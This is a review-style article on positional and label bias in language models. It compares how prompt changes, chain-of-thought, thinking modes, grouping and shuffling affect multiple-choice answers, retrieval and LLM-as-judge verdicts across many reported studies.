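Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found a similar preference for labels when they tested 20 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. For example, Falcon-inst-40B, an open model, scored 51.5% on MMLU with the answers in their usual places. Its score rose to 69.1% when the researchers moved every correct answer to D and fell to 38.3% when they moved them all to A.

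Five solved examples often reduced this bias but could also redirect it. Llama-30B chose C too rarely without examples and too often with them. All questions on a subject used the same fixed set of examples, yet models from the same family did not shift in any common pattern. The answers in the examples therefore probably do not fully explain the shifts, and a user could not have predicted the new bias from the model's family.

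The researchers tested several other prompt changes on GPT-3.5 only. In the table, "imbalance" is the measure described earlier of how uneven results are across letters, and ARC is the set of school science questions. Accuracy is in percent and imbalance in percentage points.

| Prompt | MMLU imbalance | MMLU accuracy | ARC imbalance | ARC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.5 | 67.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 |
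| With fairness instruction | 6.1 | 66.3 | 3.9 | 84.2 |
| With chain-of-thought prompting | 4.5 | 66.8 | 3.4 | 84.5 |
| Options labelled 1 to 4 | 3.8 | 65.8 | 2.1 | 82.3 |
| Options labelled (A) to (D) | 8.1 | 66.5 | 4.0 | 82.4 |
| No labels | 1.0 | 66.7 | 0.6 | 84.9 |

The fairness instruction made the imbalance slightly worse on both benchmarks. Putting the letters in parentheses raised the imbalance by 2.6 points on MMLU, over four times as much as the instruction did, so changes of a point or less may only reflect the model's sensitivity to small differences in wording. The same caution applies to chain-of-thought prompting, which helped a little on MMLU and not at all on ARC.

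The model's imbalance fell to 1.0 without labels, which showed that most of it was token bias. This also helps to explain why the instruction failed. Telling the model that the options had been shuffled addresses a preference for certain places in the list, which was the smaller part of the imbalance. The researchers did not try an instruction that warned against favouring particular letters, or test the fairness instruction on a model whose bias was mainly positional.

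Zheng, Zhou and colleagues concluded from their tests of the fairness instruction and chain-of-thought prompting that simple prompt engineering cannot remove the bias. That is a broad conclusion from one wording of each, tried on one model. Removing the option labels also changes the prompt, and it worked. They considered it impractical because it usually lowered accuracy, but this happened mainly in open models, which they scored by comparing the probabilities of the full option texts. GPT-3.5 wrote out its chosen option instead, and its accuracy fell by 0.5 points on MMLU and rose by 0.6 on ARC.

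### Steering prompts on thirteen models

Guo and Vosoughi (2024) tested instructions more broadly in *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models*, using 13 models and eight tasks. In five tasks, the model chose a label for a text from a shuffled list of several dozen. In the other three, it summarised 5, 10 or 20 short news items, and the researchers measured which items the summary resembled most.

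They divided each list into thirds. A model that ignored position would choose labels from each third about 33% of the time. They recorded a primacy effect if a model chose from the first third more than 40% of the time, and defined recency and middle effects in the same way. For summaries, they applied the threshold to a similarity score. They found a primacy effect in 73 of the 104 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 showed position effects on the summaries but none on the label tasks.

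Each of six prompts added one steering sentence to the plain prompt. Two directed the model's attention to the last third of the list, two to the middle third, and two asked for even attention to all parts. Testing the prompts on 13 models and eight tasks gave 624 trials. The published counts add up to 115 trials (18%) in which the type of bias changed. The change followed the instruction in 69 of these. For example, all six prompts changed how FlanT5-3B summarised ten articles, but only one change went in the requested direction.

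To measure the strength of the bias on the label tasks, Guo and Vosoughi used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's distribution of choices P and a reference distribution R:

JS(P, R) = ½ Σ P_i log(P_i / M_i) + ½ Σ R_i log(R_i / M_i), where M_i = (P_i + R_i) / 2

The measure is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they diverge. Prompts that did not change the type of bias usually changed its strength very little. Guo and Vosoughi call this a "zero-or-all" effect, in which a prompt either transforms the distribution of choices or leaves it nearly unchanged.

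The pattern may be less sharp than the name suggests. With a 40% threshold, a fall from 41% to 39% counts as a change of type, while a fall from 90% to 45% does not. The strength figures are also averages over all the prompts that caused no switch, so they could be close to zero even if some prompts strengthened the bias and others weakened it. A few averages were not small, however. On a task with 60 labels, the prompts that left the type of bias unchanged in Llama2-13B strengthened it by 0.15 on average.

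The researchers also tested whether a model's distribution of choices depends more on the model or on the prompt. They used a clustering algorithm to group similar distributions, then compared the groups with the actual models and prompts using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. The index was between 0.18 and 0.39 for models, depending on the task, and between −0.02 and 0.06 for prompts.

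None of the six steering sentences produced even choices in every model. If one had, the resulting distributions would have formed a group of their own and raised the agreement with the prompt. However, the model was likely to matter more than the prompt from the start, because the researchers varied the prompts by only one sentence, while the models came from several families and ranged from 3 to at least 70 billion weights.

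Chain-of-thought prompting gave better but uneven results on the label tasks. The prompt asked for a short explanation that analysed all the choices before naming one. Across the 55 combinations of model and task with a measurable bias, the bias weakened in 39, strengthened in 15 and stayed the same in one. It weakened on every task in Llama2-7B and on all four tasks with a measurable bias in Llama2-70B, but strengthened on all five tasks in Llama2-13B.

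Three versions of GPT-3.5 became more biased on the banking queries and mostly less biased on the other tasks. Wang and colleagues had seen no benefit from chain-of-thought prompting in GPT-3.5, but that finding may have depended on the version and task they tested. The prompt asked the model both to consider every option and to explain itself, so we can't tell from the results which instruction helped.

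In the published version, Guo and Vosoughi (2025) write that they believe these effects are inherently rooted in language models. They advise users to offer two choices instead of many where possible, keep prompts short and put crucial information first. This last step suits the many models with a primacy effect, but it would be wrong for Qwen2.5-7B, which did best in tests by Menschikov and colleagues when the relevant text came last.

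### Instructions that point to a place

Zhang, Meng and Collier tested instructions that tell the model where to look. They gave five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters either three or nine documents, only one of which contained the answer. Position words such as "midsection" had almost no effect, even when they were correct.

Instructions that gave a document's number worked much better. When the documents were numbered and the prompt included the number of the one containing the answer, accuracy improved in all of the models. Llama-2-chat gained between 4 and 10 points. The researchers also measured attention in one model, Mistral-Instruct-v0.2, and found that it rose for whichever document's number was in the prompt, even if that document was the wrong one.

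When the researchers replaced the number labelling each document with the word "beginning", "midsection" or "tail", the instruction to use the midsection worked nearly as well as one that used a number. The models could apparently match a word in the instruction to the same word in front of a document, but they could not work out which documents were in the middle of an unlabelled list.

A wrong pointer did more harm than a right one did good. When the answer was in the first document and the instruction named another, Llama-2-chat's accuracy fell by about 25 points. Suppose that a correct pointer adds g points, a wrong one costs ℓ points, and the pointer is correct with probability q. On average the instruction helps only if

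q × g > (1 − q) × ℓ, which means q > ℓ / (g + ℓ)

If a wrong pointer lowers accuracy by 25 points and a correct one raises it by 10, the pointer must be right more than 71% of the time to improve accuracy overall. If the gain is only 4 points, that threshold rises to 86%. A random guess among three documents is right 33% of the time. The exact thresholds would vary with the position of the answer, which is unknown in real use, as Zhang, Meng and Collier acknowledge. Someone with a search tool accurate enough to identify the right document might do better to send the model only that document, since Llama-2-chat answered 84% of the questions correctly when it received the right document alone.

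Menschikov and colleagues put a relevance score in front of each text, a hint that a search tool could supply automatically. The relevant text scored 1 and the others 0. The prompt explained the scale and told the model to choose texts with high scores. The table gives accuracy in percent, calculated from the published results by averaging over three positions of the relevant text.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, no scores | Qwen2.5-7B, correct scores | Llama3-8B, no scores | Llama3-8B, correct scores |
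|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.1 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Russian | 93.9 | 93.4 | 88.7 | 91.6 |
| German | 64.0 | 64.4 | 67.8 | 63.2 |
| Hindi | 62.4 | 60.4 | 68.3 | 49.1 |
| Vietnamese | 70.7 | 70.5 | 70.0 | 73.5 |

The results suggest that even perfectly accurate hints gave no dependable benefit, which is surprising. Accuracy fell in seven of the ten cases but rose in German for Qwen and in Russian and Vietnamese for Llama. Most of the differences were small. Llama's overall average fell because of Hindi; across the other four languages, it was 0.3 points higher with the hints. These figures don't quite support the researchers' conclusion that such hints consistently lower accuracy in all five languages.

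The scores did not remove positional bias either. Llama's position gap narrowed from 4.0 to 2.0 points in Russian and from 8.1 to 5.0 in Vietnamese, but stayed above 8 points in Hindi. Qwen's gap widened from 1.3 to 4.6 points in Vietnamese.

The prompt's instruction to reply that there was no answer if none of the scores was high enough may have caused part of the damage. When the researchers gave every text a score of 0, including the relevant one, Llama's accuracy in Hindi with the relevant text last fell to 3.8%, compared with 64.4% without scores. The model was largely following the instruction in that case. If it also misread some of the correct scores, it would have declined questions it could otherwise have answered.

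### Asking for balance across a whole quiz

An instruction about position can work very well when the model chooses the positions itself. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) asked ten models to write multiple-choice questions and recorded where each model put the correct answer. All ten had clear preferences. Llama models often put it at A, Gemini models preferred B and C, and nearly all used D too rarely.

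The researchers scored the imbalance by adding up how far the share of correct answers at each of the four letters was from 25%:

bias = |p_A − 0.25| + |p_B − 0.25| + |p_C − 0.25| + |p_D − 0.25|

The score is 0 if the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters and 1.5 if they all have the same letter. For questions about news articles, it was 0.85 for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 0.57 for Gemini-3-Pro. When the researchers added one sentence asking for approximately equal numbers of correct answers at each letter, both scores fell to almost zero. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, another model trained to reason before it answers, also improved substantially on the tasks it took, but smaller models still struggled.

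This is strong evidence that an instruction can override a position preference in a capable model, at least in this kind of task. Each prompt asked for many questions at once, sixteen per article in the news task, so a model could count the letters it had used and adjust the rest. A model choosing a product from a list makes only one choice, so it has no earlier answers to balance against, and that choice alone doesn't show whether position influenced it. Balance also doesn't guarantee randomness, since a quiz whose answers repeated A, B, C, D in order would get a perfect score of 0 despite having a pattern that students would soon notice.

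Removing the letters had the opposite effect here from its effect in GPT-3.5's multiple-choice tests. When Tang and colleagues asked the models to write four unlabelled options and then state the correct one, nine of the ten models put the correct answer first significantly more often. In DeepSeek-Reasoner, the share rose from 28.5% to 55.2%. Removing labels to avoid token bias may therefore make the results worse if the model is writing the options instead of choosing among them.

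### One added sentence for long documents

The largest reported improvement from a change of wording comes from Anthropic. Its Claude 2.1 model could take in 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages, but often failed to answer a question based on one sentence buried in that text. *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (Willison, 2023) describes how Anthropic added the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" at the end of the prompt, as the opening of Claude's reply. This raised the model's score on the company's test from 27% to 98%.

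A score of 98% leaves little room for positional bias. If the test had covered ten positions equally, the formula given earlier would limit the position gap to 20 points. For this task, then, adding a few words made nearly all positions usable without changing the model's weights or requiring the user to know where the sentence was.

However, the original failures may have had little to do with position. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context prompt hack shows the weirdness of LLMs*, the added words seem to overcome the model's reluctance to answer from a single sentence, especially one that looks out of place in its document. If so, Claude 2.1 could already find the sentence but would not rely on it. The test also had only one sentence that answered the question. In a list of twenty plausible products, a model has to compare candidates that are all somewhat relevant, and quoting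 the most relevant one first would not prevent it from choosing that one by position.

Anthropic's later advice still involves finding the evidence before answering. Willison (2024) reports in *Long context prompting tips* that the company suggests asking Claude to extract direct quotes from long documents before it carries out the task. Anthropic's *Long context tips* also recommends placing long documents near the top of the prompt and the question at the end. The company says this order can improve response quality by up to 30% in tests, especially with complex inputs that include several documents.

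## Larger models and reasoning before the answer

Most of the models in the tests above date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a much broader test of recent models. They found that positional bias was generally weaker in larger models and described thinking models, which reason at length before they answer, as "nearly immune" to it. Many recent models let users switch this thinking mode on or off. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt also reduced the bias in most of the models, which is the main evidence against a general claim that prompt changes fail.

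### Four prompts on multiple-choice questions

The researchers tested five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, two DeepSeek models and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest, has 1.7 billion weights, while DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion. Each model answered about 14,000 MMLU questions four times, with the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn.

Two of the prompts asked for an immediate answer, one without examples and one with five. The other two asked for written reasoning first, again with and without examples. Thinking mode was off. The table gives the position gap, in percentage points, for each model and prompt.

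| Model | Immediate answer | Immediate answer, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
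| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

When the models answered immediately, the five examples made the bias much worse in three of them. In Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. This accuracy gap more than doubled in Qwen3-30B and rose from 1.6 to 10.1 points in DeepSeek-V3.2. It narrowed in the other five models, but by no more than 4.4 points.

The letters of the correct answers in the examples might explain some of this damage, but the paper describes them inconsistently. According to the results section, the letters may be unevenly distributed, but according to the conclusion, an even distribution may have made the bias worse. Five examples cannot be spread evenly over four letters, and without the counts, readers cannot tell whether the models were copying the most common letter.

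Asking for step-by-step reasoning, without examples, narrowed the gap in six of the eight models. Among the larger models, Qwen3-235B improved most, from 12.1 to 2.7 points. GPT-5.2's gap did not change, and DeepSeek-V3.2's widened from 1.6 to 3.4. These results are considerably better than those for chain-of-thought prompting in the older models. With five examples that included written reasoning, the gap fell below 2 points in five of the models, but GPT-5.2's was 8.1 points, its widest in English.

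The effect of size was less regular than the paper's summary implies. Qwen3-1.7B had by far the largest average gap over the four prompts, at 20.7 points, and none of the five biggest models averaged more than 8.2. But with the plain prompt, Qwen3-235B had a wider gap than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 had a wider gap than DeepSeek-V3.2. Total size can also be misleading. Qwen3-30B, which uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, had about twice the average gap of Qwen3-32B, which uses all of them.

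### Other languages

For Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, the researchers used translations of 1,425 of the questions and the step-by-step prompt. The gaps are again in percentage points.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
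| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

GPT-5.2's gap of 20.8 points in Chinese equals nearly 300 questions, far too many to be due to chance. Qwen3-32B, one of the steadiest models in English, had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic. Only DeepSeek-V4 stayed below 4 points in every language. Using a large model and asking it to reason therefore does not guarantee balanced results, and a test in English may not predict how a model behaves in another language.

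### Twenty documents

The study's other task was the twenty-passage test from *Lost in the Middle*, with the relevant passage at the same five positions. The researchers asked 500 questions each in English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. Thinking mode was again off for the main comparison.

Averaged over the four languages, the gap was 8.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.2 for GPT-5.2. The other six models were all between 3.2 and 4.1, and DeepSeek-V4 did no better than Qwen3-8B. A gap of 2 points is only about ten questions out of 500. Because the gap is measured between the best and worst of five results, random variation alone will usually produce a small one. Some of these models may have had almost no positional bias on this task.

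However, the task was probably easier than the original, because Li and colleagues drew the irrelevant passages at random instead of choosing ones related to the question. The passages were also short, and much longer inputs can change the pattern. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that as prompts filled more of a model's maximum input length, the advantage of early positions shrank, while that of late positions stayed about the same.

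### The results with thinking mode

Li and colleagues tested thinking mode only in DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. On the multiple-choice questions, thinking mode made DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy vary less between positions. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy was already nearly even across positions, and it fell slightly with thinking mode on. The researchers suspect that the model overthought simple questions. In the twenty-document task, both models' results varied less between positions when they reasoned first. The paper graphs these comparisons but doesn't list the gaps.

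Two models from one company are a narrow basis for a claim about thinking models in general. GPT-5.2's large gap in Chinese shows that ordinary chain-of-thought prompting isn't always enough to remove positional bias in a large model, but it doesn't directly contradict the claim about thinking models, because thinking mode was off.

To find out why thinking helped, the researchers looked at 65 document questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly at more positions with thinking than without. In 38.4% of them, the model without thinking had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting information in the documents. In 27.7%, it had not cited the most relevant document. The remaining 33.9% had no clear explanation.

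These percentages are better evidence for why accuracy rose than for why bias fell. A question would count among the 65 if the ordinary mode got it wrong at all five positions and the thinking mode got it right at all five, even though neither mode was sensitive to position. The analysis also left out questions on which thinking made the results worse.

### How accuracy can hide a preference

A model that knows the answer has no need to fall back on a preferred position. Suppose it knows a share k of the answers and gets those right wherever they appear. On the rest, it chooses position i with probability p_i. Then

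accuracy with the correct answer at i = k + (1 − k) × p_i

position gap = 100 × (1 − k) × (largest p_i − smallest p_i)

Two models might, when guessing, both choose their most favoured position 60% of the time and their least favoured 10% of the time. If one answers 60% of the questions correctly without guessing, its gap between the two positions is 20 points. If the other answers 95% correctly without guessing, its gap is only 2.5 points, though its preference is just as strong.

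The main weakness of the "nearly immune" conclusion is that Li and colleagues used factual questions with a single right answer, many of which a large model can simply answer. A small gap on such questions benefits anyone who asks similar ones, but the preference could reappear when the candidates are hard to tell apart. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that positional bias in judging is strongest when the answers are close in quality. The close repeat of the Amazon shopping task with DeepSeek-R1 also suggests this, since reasoning cannot establish what a customer will buy next.

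### Thinking models as judges

Comparing two answers from other models is a harder test, because the better one is often a matter of opinion. Thinking still helps in some of these experiments. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-4B compare pairs of answers in both orders, with thinking on and off. Thinking raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped from 83.4% to 91.3%.

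The improvement varied by type of question. Consistency rose from 76.4% to 96.4% on reasoning problems and from 72.8% to only 80.0% on difficult chat comparisons, but stayed at 95.3% on ordinary chat.

Thinking also improved accuracy more than worked examples did. Adding seven solved comparisons to the ordinary prompt raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 4.5 points but took about eight times as much computation. Thinking raised it by 10.5 points with less than twice the computation of the ordinary prompt.

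Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*. They reported that DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its outputs consistently favoured the second answer across four sets of answer pairs in which people had marked the better one. The table compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same family. Each cell gives the accuracy, in percent, when the better answer came first and then when it came second.

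| Dataset | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | 39 / 93 | 60 / 85 |
| Orca-DPO | 59 / 91 | 71 / 82 |
| Py-DPO | 61 / 93 | 76 / 79 |
| Truthy-DPO | 59 / 79 | 73 / 78 |

DeepSeek-R1 favoured the second answer every time, but far less than DeepSeek-V3 did. The average difference between the two orders was 11 points for R1 and 34.5 for V3. Thinking may therefore have removed most, but not all, of this family's bias. GPT-4o also got steadier results than V3 without a thinking mode, averaging a difference of about 8 points. The smaller thinking model was less consistent than the paper's summary suggests, and did better on Orca-DPO when the better answer came first.

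The same study also used factual questions with ten options. In chemistry, DeepSeek-R1 scored 92% with the correct option first and 91% with it last, compared with 57% and 37% for DeepSeek-V3. R1 answered nearly all the questions correctly, so the small difference between its scores may partly reflect the ceiling described above.

### Prompt changes for reasoning judges

Wang, Lou and colleagues then tried adding three things to the prompt. The first was an instruction to pay equal attention to all options and, if necessary, to shuffle them mentally. The second was a request for the model to reflect on whether its reasoning was biased. The third was a set of five solved examples. The table shows the percentage accuracy when the better or correct answer came first and when it came last. "Preferences" means the Truthy-DPO pairs.

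| Model and task | No addition | Fairness instruction | Self-reflection | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, preferences | 74 / 78 | 75 / 76 | 72 / 80 | 62 / 78 |
| DeepSeek-V3, preferences | 69 / 79 | 72 / 82 | 78 / 83 | 66 / 81 |
| GPT-4o, preferences | 69 / 76 | 66 / 75 | 69 / 74 | 72 / 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, chemistry | 92 / 91 | 92 / 92 | 92 / 94 | 93 / 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3, chemistry | 57 / 37 | 60 / 38 | 60 / 38 | 35 / 40 |

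The fairness instruction reduced DeepSeek-R1's small gap on preferences from 4 points to 1 but left DeepSeek-V3's at 10. Self-reflection doubled R1's gap and halved V3's. With the five examples, R1's gap widened to 16 points, and GPT-4o switched from favouring the second answer to favouring the first. The examples narrowed V3's gap in chemistry from 20 points to 5, but only because V3 lost 22 points of accuracy when the correct option came first.

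The paper's headline improvements of up to 27% were for a different bias, the tendency to follow a false claim about what most people chose. None of the additions reduced positional bias by a comparable amount. The examples may have been badly suited to reducing it. In the sample the paper prints, the prompt includes a hint that the first option is most likely to be correct, and the solution includes reasons to ignore it. This teaches the model to resist a misleading hint, which is a different problem from an unprompted preference for a position.

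The starting figures also call for some caution, because DeepSeek-V3's accuracy with the better answer first is 69% in the test of prompt changes and 59% in the main comparison, although both figures appear to describe the same condition.

### Net preference and changed verdicts

In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes predicted that three models with a thinking architecture would have almost no positional bias as judges. They showed 21 models pairs of chatbot answers in both orders and measured

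bias = |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.038, below the predicted limit of 0.05. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 0.094, both worse than the older GPT-4o at 0.045. But several recent models were almost perfectly even, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.004 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.002. Two smaller or cheaper models had the highest scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125) and Qwen3-8B (0.192).

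This measure can miss much of the effect of order because opposite errors cancel. Let a be the share of pairs in which the judge chooses the first answer both times, and b the share in which it chooses the second both times. If there are no ties, the score is |a − b| / 2. A judge with a = b = 20% would score zero, though 40% of its verdicts would depend on the order. If we ignore ties, GPT-5.4's score of 0.083 means that at least 17% of its verdicts depended on the order.

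Other studies of judges found the same distinction. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports negligible net bias on controlled pairs, at most 0.04, but the models sometimes reversed their verdicts when the order changed. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models compared chatbot answers that contained advertising, a task with no objectively right answer. Even the most consistent judge failed the swap test in 24.4% of comparisons, and the average was 31.4%.

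The task also affects a model's net preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a modest 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' tests, but when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second position in both orders for 794 pairs and the first position in both orders for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced on the same summaries, with 68 and 38 pairs respectively.

Norman and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave highly repeatable verdicts despite their strong bias. Repeating a question to a biased judge, with the answers in the same order, may produce the same biased verdict.

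### A test with harder comparisons

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested judges on comparisons that strong models often get wrong. They took experiment designs from published machine learning papers and made a flawed copy of each by changing about 2% of the text. They then asked 22 models, nearly all with thinking on, to choose the sounder of the two designs, presented in both orders. The test had 1,858 pairs, and human checks suggested that about 86% of them had a valid answer.

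GPT-5.2 chose correctly in only one of the two orders for 382 pairs (21%), DeepSeek V4 Pro for 438 (24%) and Claude Opus 4.6 for 871 (47%). The earlier results for Opus and DeepSeek evidently did not carry over to this harder task. Opus 4.6 had shown almost no net preference when it compared chatbot answers, and DeepSeek-V4 had been among the steadiest models on multiple-choice questions.

These percentages probably exaggerate how often order matters. The researchers removed pairs that certain models solved in both orders, which left a higher proportion of difficult cases. They also usually asked each question only once per order, so some changed answers may have been random. But random changes would not favour one order, and when a model was right in only one order, it was usually the one with the sound design first.

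A separate model checked the reasoning behind the answers that were correct in only one order and found that Opus 4.6 had identified the planted flaw in 92% of them. The models were therefore not just guessing in these cases, but Opus 4.6 still chose the flawed design when the order was reversed. Reasoning can uncover the relevant problem without reliably leading the model to the right choice.

More reasoning effort raised the share of pairs that each model solved in both orders, with diminishing returns. On 896 of the harder pairs, telling Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the prompt that one design contained a deliberate flaw also improved their results, and naming the type of flaw improved them further. In practice, someone comparing two proposals seldom has that information. The strongest models were also much better at the task. Claude Opus 5 solved 77.9% of all pairs in both orders, while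 Opus 4.6 solved 43%.

### When longer reasoning goes with more bias

*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) reports that a given model shows more positional bias when its reasoning is longer. The study tested thirteen combinations of model and reasoning mode on multiple-choice questions. According to a summary by NeuronFeed, twelve of them showed this pattern even after the analysis controlled for accuracy, with correlations from 0.11 to 0.41. The full DeepSeek-R1 had an overall bias score of only 0.019, but its score was 0.071 for the longest quarter of its reasoning chains.

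Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, which could explain some of this, so the researchers also cut reasoning chains short and had the models continue from different points. When one small model resumed from later points, it switched to an option in its preferred position in 32% of cases, compared with 16% from earlier points. This is better evidence that the reasoning itself can strengthen the bias.

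The finding is compatible with *Tampered ML*, where extra effort helped. Greater effort can make a model more accurate on average even if the model is still least certain and most biased on the questions it reasons about longest. A small average bias score could hide those cases.

Chain-of-thought prompting can also increase positional bias when a question has no correct answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four models with 8 or 9 billion weights on economic choices and estimated a position parameter for each, where zero means no bias. Asking for reasoning raised the parameter from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2. In Qwen3-8B it went from 0.31 to −1.14, a stronger bias in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues had found a small improvement from step-by-step reasoning in a Qwen3 model of the same size, but on exam questions.

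### Models that answer without reasoning

Many applications still use fast models that choose an option in a single step. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, tested ten of them and measured worst-case accuracy, which counts a question as solved only if the model is right in every order tried. On a set of difficult exam questions, the models' worst-case accuracy was between 13.5% and 64.2% lower than their average accuracy. Larger models tended to do better, but the drop for one with 27 billion weights was only about 3 percentage points smaller than for one with 2.2 billion.

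OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options but only 44.2% with 151. However, the test used as many orders as there were options, so it was much harder to pass with the longer list. A model that made random errors in 0.5% of its answers would keep about 98.5% of its accuracy over four orders and 47% over 151. The drop therefore doesn't prove that each reordering did more damage in the longer list.

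Recommendation systems raise a similar problem because they often need a full ranking. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) found that reordering the candidates could change which of two items a model preferred. It also found that distributing recommendations more fairly across positions did not necessarily make those preferences consistent.

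Positional bias also affects reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found it in both free-text and multiple-choice tests, and reduced it by removing a pattern associated with position from the reward models' internal calculations. They say that training with flawed reward models could cause positional bias in language models.

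## Splitting, repeating or reordering the list

Most of the prompt changes described so far ask a model to handle order well. Users can instead change what the model reads by showing it a few candidates at a time, shuffling the list between calls, or including the whole prompt twice. These methods also leave the model's weights unchanged, but the best of them reduce order effects more reliably than instructions do. They work by changing the order of the candidates, or how much of the list the model can use when it processes each one.

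### Grouping in separate calls

The hierarchical prompt in the 2024 shopping experiment described five groups but left all twenty products in one input. Separate calls divide the list itself. Each of the first five calls contains the customer's history and four products, from which the model picks one. The seventeenth product in the original list, for example, is now first in a list of four. In a sixth call, the model chooses among the five winners.

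Shorter lists seem to weaken order effects. In their 2026 study of decision models, Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion weights and varied the number of options in a task where it sorted users' requests by purpose. The model's worst-case accuracy was 0.8 points below its average with four options, 4.8 points below with twenty and 11.0 points below with sixty. Part of this widening gap again reflects the study's stricter test for longer lists.

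Order still matters inside each group and again in the final round. If the model picks the correct candidate from its group with probability a, and then from the five winners with probability b, its overall accuracy is

accuracy = a × b

Suppose a and b are each 90% when the correct candidate comes first and 80% when it comes anywhere else. A correct candidate at position 1 of the original list comes first in both its group and the final call, so the model finds it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. A correct candidate at position 6 comes first in neither, so the model finds it 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. The gap is 10 points in each call but 17 points overall. Grouping therefore helps only if the preference is much weaker in short lists than in the long one. Mistakes in the group calls also can't be corrected later, because a candidate that loses in its group never reaches the final call.

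Search systems often use a related method called sliding windows. The model ranks a few items at the end of the list, then moves toward the front in overlapping steps, carrying the best items along. *Beyond Sampling* (Do, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared this with ranking all 100 candidates at once. On film recommendations, GPT-4o's ranking-quality score (out of 100) was 37.8 with windows and 37.0 without. With windows, Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 24.2 to 13.1, and ranking took 56 hours instead of 7. Sliding windows also create their own order effect, because an item at the end of the list must rank among the best in every window to reach the top, while an item at the front must do so in only one.

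Liu and colleagues tested a two-stage method that worked much better. The model first scored each option on its own, so the options had no order. It then compared the best-scoring options in every rotation of a shortlist, and the researchers averaged the results. Over seven datasets, this raised worst-case accuracy from 57.5% to 68.5% and eliminated the gap between worst-case and average accuracy. However, it used 14 to 32 times as many tokens as a single call.

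### Evidence from long summaries

Researchers have also tried separate calls for summarising long documents, where models tend to neglect the middle. Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, collected 225 documents whose important content began at least 1,200 words in. They cut each document into blocks of about 1,500 words, x₁ to x_k, and compared two methods. In hierarchical summarisation, the model summarises each block in its own call and then summarises the summaries:

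y_i = LLM(x_i), then y = LLM(y₁, …, y_k)

In incremental summarisation, the model updates a running summary as it reads each new block:

y_i = LLM(y_{i−1}, x_i)

The researchers also tried a plain prompt with one added sentence asking the model to pay attention to the middle. The table gives a score for how many word pairs each summary shares with a reference summary, and higher scores are better.

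| Model | Plain prompt | Sentence about the middle | Hierarchical | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 11.0 | 10.7 | 11.3 | 12.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 11.1 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 11.9 |
| Xgen-7B | 8.9 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
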